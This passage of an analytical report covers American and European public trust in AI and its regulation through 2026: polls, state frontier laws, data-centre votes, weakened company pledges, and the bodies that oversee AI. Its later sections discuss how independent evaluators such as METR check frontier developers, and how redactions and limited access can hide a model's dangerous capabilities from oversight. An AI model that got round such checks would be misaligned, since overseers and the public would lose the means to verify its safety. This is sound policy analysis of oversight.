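Americans already had doubts about AI companies more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 41% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in tech companies to manage AI in the public's interest, and 26% had as much confidence in the federal government. The 2026 figures are similar, though the questions differ. Congress had still not passed a general law on AI by December 2026.

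### Surveys outside the United States

Europeans and Americans held similar views before generative AI. Zhang and Dafoe found that 82% of Americans thought AI and robots needed careful management, which was close to the result of the 2017 European survey they compared it with.

Countries differ in whom their publics trust to regulate AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively and 37% trusted the United States. A median of 55% trusted their own country to do so, compared with 44% of Americans. This is roughly the opposite of the GM case, in which Americans trusted their food regulators and many Europeans did not.

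### Whether distrust of AI companies makes people want rules

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from mid-2023. The survey measured support for slowing down AI development and for banning some advanced AI, each on a seven-point scale. The researchers first predicted people's answers from characteristics such as age and politics, then added trust, and finally how dangerous people thought AI was.

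The table shows how much support changed, in standard deviations, when each attitude was one standard deviation higher:

| | Slowing AI, before adding risk | Slowing AI, after adding risk | Bans, before adding risk | Bans, after adding risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
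| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

People who distrusted AI companies wanted more regulation, as the view that distrust leads to regulation predicts. Someone whose trust in companies was one standard deviation below average scored about 0.4 points higher on the scale of support for slowing AI than someone with average trust. Among people who saw the same danger, the difference was only about 0.2 points. Personal characteristics explained 6–8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

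The larger estimate is right if distrust of companies makes people think AI is dangerous, as Flynn and colleagues assumed about the Department of Energy in Nevada. The smaller one is closer if fear of AI makes people distrust the companies. A single survey can't show which causes which.

Another problem is that the measure of trust in companies averages three questions, one of which is whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. A person could answer "no" while thinking the creators honest.

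On its own, trust in governments went with less support for slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), because people who trusted governments usually trusted companies as well. The effect in the table is positive because it compares people who trusted companies and AI equally, and because it uses a broader index that includes whether governments have the power to regulate AI. So the people who most want rules are those who trust the state but not the companies, which is close to what Pitlik and Kouba found for regulation in general.

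### What governments and voters have done

| Date | Outcome |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force, with duties that start in stages |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes a strict bill on frontier AI |
| July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| September 2025 | California passes a milder frontier law |
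| December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws, and New York's governor signs a frontier law |
| May 2026 | EU negotiators agree to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses |
| June and September 2026 | Members of Congress circulate drafts that would override state AI laws |
| 3 November 2026 | Voters go against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures |

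The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so alarm about chatbots can't have caused the EU to start writing it. The EU's predecessor similarly passed its GM law before the food scandals. The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It places heavier duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring, and on the most capable general-purpose models.

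Unlike the GM rules, which became stricter at each step, the AI Act has partly loosened. Its rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but companies and several governments argued that the rules were not ready and would hurt European firms. The rules will now apply from December 2027 for most high-risk uses and from August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Nothing suggests that Europeans had come to trust AI companies more.

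The California and New York laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires state approval before a model is released. Much of the industry opposed the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed. Public distrust may have helped lead legislators to take up frontier AI, but the companies' objections seem to have influenced how strict the laws are.

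State AI laws could lead to a national one. In Europe, differing national laws on GM crops led to strict common rules because governments hostile to the crops could block lax ones. AI companies want a single national rule, but a US state can resist a weak one only through its members of Congress. After Vermont required GM labels in 2016, Congress replaced its law with a milder national one.

### Paid persuasion

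In August 2025 investors and an OpenAI co-founder launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants light regulation and one national law. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that it began with around $100 million. The most it spent on a general-election race was $4.8 million to back the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

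The AI industry's midterm spending seems to have backfired, as Monsanto's 1998 advertising is often said to have done. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers took this as a sign that the groups knew how unpopular AI had become.

But these candidates may have lost for reasons other than the money, since Democrats won over 40 House seats from Republicans that year. The best comparison is with Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic that wants stronger safeguards. If voters were punishing the industry's candidates, Public First's candidates should have done better regardless of party. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) shows that Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races it chose,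 but Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it supported in Florida, won. Party therefore explains most of these results.

The result of the New York primary in June is also ambiguous. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to another Democrat who campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending may have defeated him without weakening his cause.

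Some groups want AI money to repel voters. One of them, Guardrails Alliance, told reporters that its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic." All ten candidates that it and an allied group targeted lost. Nine were Republicans in a bad year for their party, so the national swing could explain their defeats, but it does not easily explain the defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez.

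This episode only loosely resembles Monsanto's campaign, since Monsanto tried to change what people thought of GM food, while the AI groups tried to change who sat in Congress. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes a closer match in Republican pollster Brent Buchanan's focus groups. When Buchanan explained that data centres support services such as GPS and Netflix, some participants replied that those already worked fine. Europeans had similarly asked why anyone would alter food that was already good.

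### Towns that host data centres

Training and running large AI models takes data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and often water. People who live nearby bear much of the burden, while customers everywhere get the benefits. The proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain was unpopular in Nevada for similar reasons.

In November 2026 voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts five complete bans and twelve partial ones among the 27. Voters went the other way only in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a proposed review of large developments. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio. According to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, several towns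 there banned only centres that use more than 25 megawatts, which still rules out the giant sites that frontier developers want.

These towns were not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people have already organised. But national polls also suggest that opposition is widespread. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral, so 70% of those who took a side were opposed.

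Distrust of AI developers explains only part of the opposition to data centres. Voters also gave practical reasons, such as water use, noise and pressure on the electricity grid. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds that Black environmental organisers had fought such projects for years. Politicians also campaigned on electricity bills. Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 race for governor of Virginia partly by promising to make data centres "pay their fair share", according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the panel that Mills reports on that the objections were not irrational, but that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings.

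Of the three histories, nuclear waste is the closest match, but the towns are in a stronger position than Nevada was. Nevada could only delay a project that Congress had imposed on it, whereas many American towns can refuse a data centre through local planning rules. Developers can then go elsewhere, as the Swedish waste company did when two northern towns voted no, but they need many willing towns, while a waste company needs only one. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data-centre capacity. Local votes could therefore slow frontier AI more than either state's frontier law does, even though they don't assess how safe the models are.

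### Protection from lawsuits and from state laws

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill giving AI developers immunity from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In exchange, developers would have to publish details of how the models work and what they can't do. Congress has not passed the bill.

Like the 1986 vaccine act, the bill offers companies conditional protection. But Congress passed the act to keep the whooping-cough vaccine available, whereas frontier AI developers are expanding as fast as they can, so nobody can yet argue that lawsuits threaten the supply. Unlike the act, the bill also has no public fund for people who are harmed. The two cases would be more alike if insurers refused to cover AI. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies.

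Congress has considered freedom from state laws more seriously than any other protection. The December 2025 executive order (EO 14365, according to *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*) told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that the order defies voters in Democratic and Republican states, from California to South Dakota.

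A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It would also have written existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

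Senate negotiators offered more in September, in a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people. It would normally make a company easier to sue, so this part of the draft would have nearly the opposite effect of a liability shield.

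These drafts most resemble the 2016 law that overrode Vermont's GM labeling law. The 1986 act had a broader coalition because parents who blamed the vaccine helped negotiate it. Nobody has yet persuaded the AI industry's critics to accept a similar bargain.

### Promises that developers weakened

Frontier developers have made many voluntary promises about safety and have later abandoned or weakened some of them:

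- **OpenAI** promised in July 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on research into controlling AI much more capable than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders left. One of them said that safety had taken second place to products.
- **Google** removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance from its principles in February 2025.
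- **Anthropic** had committed itself to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals carried on.

Developers have also kept some promises. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and safeguards against misuse to a new model because it could not rule out that the model had reached a danger level set out in its policy.

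The nearest parallel is the US Department of Agriculture's decision to drop the weed checks it had proposed for GM plants. People who followed either case had good reason to doubt the next assurance. However, AI companies made their promises on their own, so nobody outside could hold them to the terms, whereas a town that agrees to host nuclear waste has at least negotiated with the developer.

There is little sign that the broken promises affected public opinion. Pew's measure of distrust in AI companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, although Google removed its pledge in between. Anthropic's change came the day after the 2026 interviews ended, so it could not have affected that figure. Most people have probably never read a company's safety policy, but campaigners and legislators have, and they see a weakened promise as a reason to turn voluntary commitments into law.

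California's law partly does this. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but lets them change a framework, even to weaken it, if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

**Many people use AI chatbots and often find them helpful.** Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from about a third in 2024 to 49% in 2026. About 30% of all adults, or roughly six in ten users, said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% of all adults said chatbots hurt it. Shoppers never saw a benefit like this in GM food. One might therefore expect AI to escape the fate of GM crops, as did the mobile phones that Gaskell and colleagues compared with GM food.

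Using AI has not made people trust the industry, though. Gallup reports that the share of adults under 30 who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, yet younger adults use ChatGPT the most. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who use AI every day said they were worried about it. Some of them have little choice, since 31% of employed adults say their job requires AI. People who rely on a technology they distrust are likely to want it regulated rather than banned.

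About three-quarters of Americans in the same survey also wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and employers to disclose when it evaluates workers. Demand for labels could be the part of the GM controversy most likely to recur, because companies often add AI to services without asking customers, much as exporters mixed GM soya with conventional soya.

**Developers warn of the danger.** In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Monsanto never gave a similar warning about its seeds. The AI warnings make it harder to dismiss public fear as ignorance, as people who hold the misjudged-risk view did with GM food. Persily thinks executives' warnings about job losses and other risks have added to public anxiety, on top of an older distrust of social media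 companies. The warnings could also build trust, since people usually believe those who speak against their own interest. That may not happen if people suspect the companies want rules that keep out competitors. None of the 2026 surveys tested this.

People also seem to fear smaller harms more than extinction. In the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues used, the average answer was slightly below the scale's midpoint on whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, and well above it on whether AI might harm future generations.

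**No single scandal has turned the public against AI.** AI has had no equivalent of mad cow disease or the Cutter incident. The closest is probably the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zhang and Dafoe ran their survey nearly three months after the story broke and found that more than four in ten Americans had no confidence in Facebook on AI. But their pilot survey had found unusually low confidence in the company a year earlier. Distrust of AI developers seems to have built up slowly, from several sources. A serious accident could still change the rules quickly, probably most quickly if people could see the fault and officials could fix it, as they could with the polio vaccine.

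### Checking the 2017 warnings of a "GM-style" backlash

In 2017 several British experts warned that AI risked a public backlash like the one against GM crops. They worried that the technology was falling into private hands, threatened people's jobs and lacked effective oversight.

The 2017 warnings were largely right about what would worry people. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, and most Americans distrust both the companies and the government on AI. But Europeans' rejection of GM crops drove the crops out of shops and stopped approvals, whereas AI use has grown steadily and no Western government has halted the release of new models for long. Voters have turned against data centres, a target missing from those warnings.

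How strong the backlash appears depends on how pollsters measure it. Buchanan's firm found that AI was the main reason for only 1% of votes in the midterms. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial one. These findings can all be true, because few people choose a candidate over a single issue, even one that matters to them. American support for GM labels was similarly widespread but weakly held.

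The American experience with GM food suggests that this kind of opinion can last for years without producing strict national rules. The new Congress will test whether AI is different. Hashim thinks that AI decided few votes outside local contests, but that strong AI legislation has become much more likely because Democrats won both houses. If Congress passes a law that overrides the states and requires little of the companies, the industry's organisation will have mattered more than public distrust. If it passes strict rules while two-thirds of Americans still want more regulation, that will be the best American example of distrust leading to regulation, although party control would explain the timing.

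## What could win or lose trust for the bodies that oversee AI

Two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to enforce a strict AI law, if Congress passes one. Stricter radiation limits did not reassure Nevadans, because they didn't trust the agencies behind them. Americans tolerated GM food that many of them doubted, partly because they trusted the agencies regulating it.

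### Who oversees frontier AI in late 2026

An oversight body is a regulator, government testing institute or independent evaluator that checks developers. Most have no legal power to make a developer show them anything.

| Body | Who pays | What it can demand by law | What developers give it voluntarily | What it publishes | Does it also promote AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU budget | Documents, and access to general-purpose models for testing | Commitments under a code of practice | Guidance and decisions, but not trade secrets | Yes |
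| US testing centre (CAISSI) | US government, $10 million a year | Nothing | Models to test | Nothing recently | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government, about $80 million a year | Nothing | Models to test, often before release | Research and some test results | Its parent department does |
| California's regulators | State budget | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | Little | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 | No |
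| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Donors, plus free use of developers' models | Nothing | Internal data and interviews | Its conclusions, minus what the developer redacts | No |

The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model. But the office is responsible for helping Europe's AI industry grow, too.

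The US centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that a new director lost the job within days in April and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of CAISSI's parent institute now runs it temporarily. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

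The British institute has about eight times the American centre's budget. The government set it up without legal power to demand access to a model, so it too relies on agreements with developers. In 2024 the two published results from joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the state's frontier AI law, but its officials read what developers send them and don't test models themselves. New York is setting up a similar office inside its financial regulator.

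METR, based in Berkeley, is the best known of the independent evaluators. It doesn't take payment from AI companies, and donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, according to METR. It also gives technical help to the EU AI Office, a regulator that, unlike METR, has legal powers. If people lose trust in METR, some of their doubt may spread to the Office.

### Whom Americans would trust to judge a model

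Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 US adults. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a model is safe, 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic. The other 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The wording suggests the question was about a particular dispute between the two, so the answers may not apply to other companies.

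Of those who chose, about 68% chose the government. This is consistent with Pew's finding that most Americans doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, because a person can have a low opinion of both options and still prefer one. On a more general question, 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety, 16% wanted the company to have it, and 35% weren't sure.

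The survey didn't include an independent evaluator as an option. But 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety tests. Only 9% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their industry were mainly meant to protect the public.

Americans like the idea of independent review, but most of them probably couldn't name anyone who does it. For now, an evaluator's reputation therefore depends on the journalists, legislators and campaigners who read its reports. Everyone else may form an opinion only when something goes wrong, as many Europeans did about food regulators in 1996.

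### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's most ambitious published assessment so far estimated how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic, which let METR look at its internal data. If AI helps a company build better AI, each new model may arrive sooner, and outsiders will have less time to check it.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and how much Anthropic's employees used AI. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse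 individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

The main measurement uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
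| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

At twice the old rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, and at 1.3 times the old rate, as much as it used to make in about 16 months. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

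METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether a finding depended heavily on the removed information.

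METR did not endorse Anthropic's reason. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in reply that outsiders would find the work harder to verify, but defended the redactions as protecting business secrets that rival labs could use to speed up. If faster AI progress is dangerous, that is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. Anthropic profits from the secrecy either way, so its reason is hard for outsiders to judge.

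Outside readers can tell from the published ranges that the benchmark data alone are compatible with almost no speed-up, so those who believe the figure of two are relying partly on evidence they can't see. METR's notes on the redactions show which conclusions depend on that evidence. As Anthropic releases more models, other researchers can test whether public scores keep rising at the faster rate.

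Outsiders can't check the internal training data, the scores for models that Anthropic never releases, or the interviews. The 80% figure is a judgement by METR's staff, based on partly hidden evidence, and Anthropic's own employees didn't agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Readers also can't tell what Anthropic declined to show METR.

The assessment did reveal something the public would otherwise have missed. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. One of the company's own indicators implied 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR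 agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Bodies that also promote AI

The US Atomic Energy Commission lost credibility partly because it promoted the industry it regulated. CAISSI is in a similar position. Its parent is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose web page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026) describes its work on the technology as a mix of driving research, testing, writing standards and helping people apply them. The government's site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a race and adds, "We intend to win it." An official who finds a serious flaw in a leading American model would be reporting it to a government that has publicly committed to winning.

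Britain has a milder version of this problem. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute therefore tests the models of a company that its own department wants to work with, though it had no part in selling anything.

Defenders of these arrangements can say that a body with no interest in the technology's success would struggle to hire experts or get early access to models, and that ministers who want growth would give its advice less weight. A government that wants to lead in AI still has good reasons to know whether a model helps people attack its power grid. And separating promotion from oversight may not win much trust, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows. But separation has only small drawbacks, and without it people will have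 an obvious reason to doubt every favourable result.

### Dependence on developers for evidence

Developers hold nearly all the evidence about their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that AI safety claims still depend on tests that companies run themselves or on evaluators they choose. The federation wants a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies no longer pick who examines them.

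In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October six employees of the evaluator METR had Anthropic equipment and desks in its offices, though the company could still require some redactions.

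The blogger SE Gyges thinks the comparison with banks is badly misleading. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes three main criticisms:

- METR has too many ties to Anthropic. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The free tokens it accepts, which pay for using a company's models, are worth a lot of money. Some of its funding came through a programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.
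- METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

The third criticism is the most serious, because it would apply even if METR had no ties to anyone. METR's record partly answers the first criticism. It has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic several times, and a compromised evaluator would probably not have disclosed the private August estimate. But that record can't show what METR might have left out. METR also isn't the only evaluator with a funding problem. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees' personal holdings and 6% from OpenAI employees'. It says the donations came without restrictions.

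Limited access weakens a clean result even when the evaluator is completely honest. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a model can do something dangerous. An evaluator who sees everything would find the problem 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

If the developer withholds enough that the evaluator would find the problem only 40% of the time, the chance falls only to 13%. A reader who sees only the clean result can't tell whether this happened, so evaluators need to publish what they couldn't examine as well as what they found.

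Secrecy is sometimes justified, though. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. A test showing exactly how a model helped design a pathogen should not be public. Evaluators can also be hacked, and one that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and tried to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses.

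That justifies hiding dangerous details from the public, but not from every regulator. The law gives bank supervisors and drug regulators access to confidential data. A compromise already exists on a small scale. For a review in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, and METR (2026) assessed whether it agreed with the company's reasons for its redactions. If evaluators always assessed redactions this way, readers would at least know whether someone outside the company thought the secrecy was necessary. This would work better if the evaluator had a legal right to the full document.

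### Assurances stronger than the evidence

British officials told people that beef was safe when they had only failed to find evidence of harm. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a related weakness. It concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. Part of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. The company had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

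METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

Anthropic could fairly point out that its conclusion held up and that it had invited the reviewer who found the mistakes. British ministers in the early 1990s did not ask outsiders to publicly criticise their statements on beef. Publishing a correction can also build trust. But people tend to remember an assurance rather than the review that qualified it, and the next assurance may be wrong.

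Oversight bodies can give false assurances too. METR's two November reports avoided this by giving wide ranges and saying how unsure the staff were. A government under pressure to reassure voters may find that harder. CAISI's silence also avoids false assurances, but it will not comfort people who already suspect a cover-up.

### Control by the party in power

In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, showed how quickly a minister can replace a panel of scientific advisers, and trust in the CDC fell most among Democrats. Americans' confidence in the government to regulate AI already depends on who is president.

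CAISI faces the same risk. ABC News reports, citing two former officials, that the administration recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. The government has also been secretive about its plans. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. Later that month companies signed a voluntary safety pact at the White House, and by November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor them.

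The democratic argument for political control is that voters can remove a president but not a committee of experts, and that independent agencies can come to favour the industries they know best. Some people also think that being close to the president could bring CAISSI more money and attention, which it probably needs on $10 million a year. But presidents can already set policy without controlling test results. A government could let elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable while a board with fixed terms decides what to publish. Wolf's conditions for a trustworthy regulator support this division, since he treats acceptable risk as a value judgement but wants outsiders to be able to review decisions.

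The other bodies differ in how exposed they are to political pressure. No single national party controls the European Commission, though member governments can press it to go easy on companies. Voters elect California's attorney general directly. METR doesn't answer to voters, which protects it from elections but means that only its board and donors can correct it.

### Signs that trust is rising or falling

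Several events over the next few years would show which way trust is moving, and each would suggest something different about the rules:

- CAISSI starts publishing again, and one of its first reports criticises a leading American model. That would suggest that a testing centre can stay credible inside the government, and that Congress could give it a legal right of access instead of building a new agency. If it publishes only favourable results, a separate agency would be the better choice.
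- An evaluator publishes a finding that costs a developer money, such as a delayed release, and keeps its access. Voluntary arrangements would then look more durable than their critics expect. If the developer ends the access soon afterwards, legislators will have a strong argument for making it compulsory.
- A second evaluator, with the same internal data and no ties to the first, reaches a similar conclusion. Readers could then reasonably accept some redactions. If the two results are far apart, regulators would need technical staff of their own, because they couldn't rely on either.
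- The EU AI Office uses its power to test a model or fine a large developer and explains why. If it settles every disagreement in private, campaigners may question its integrity, as they did with the European Food Safety Authority, and some governments may demand national powers to restrict models.
- An accident happens after an overseer has said that a model is safe. Its records would show whether it missed the danger, knew and kept quiet, or never had the access to find out. A fault that officials can fix quickly may lead to tighter testing and little lasting distrust, as with the polio vaccine in 1955. Evidence that they knew would make a halt to new releases much more likely.
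- Confidence in the government to regulate AI changes sides after the next presidential election. People would then be judging the president more than the regulator, which would support fixed terms and a board from both parties. If confidence stays low in both parties, new federal rules may reassure few people, and more towns may use the power they already have over data centres.

Most people have no opinion of the bodies that oversee AI, so a fall in trust would be hard to detect at the moment. Pollsters could help by naming each body in their questions and explaining in a sentence what it does.
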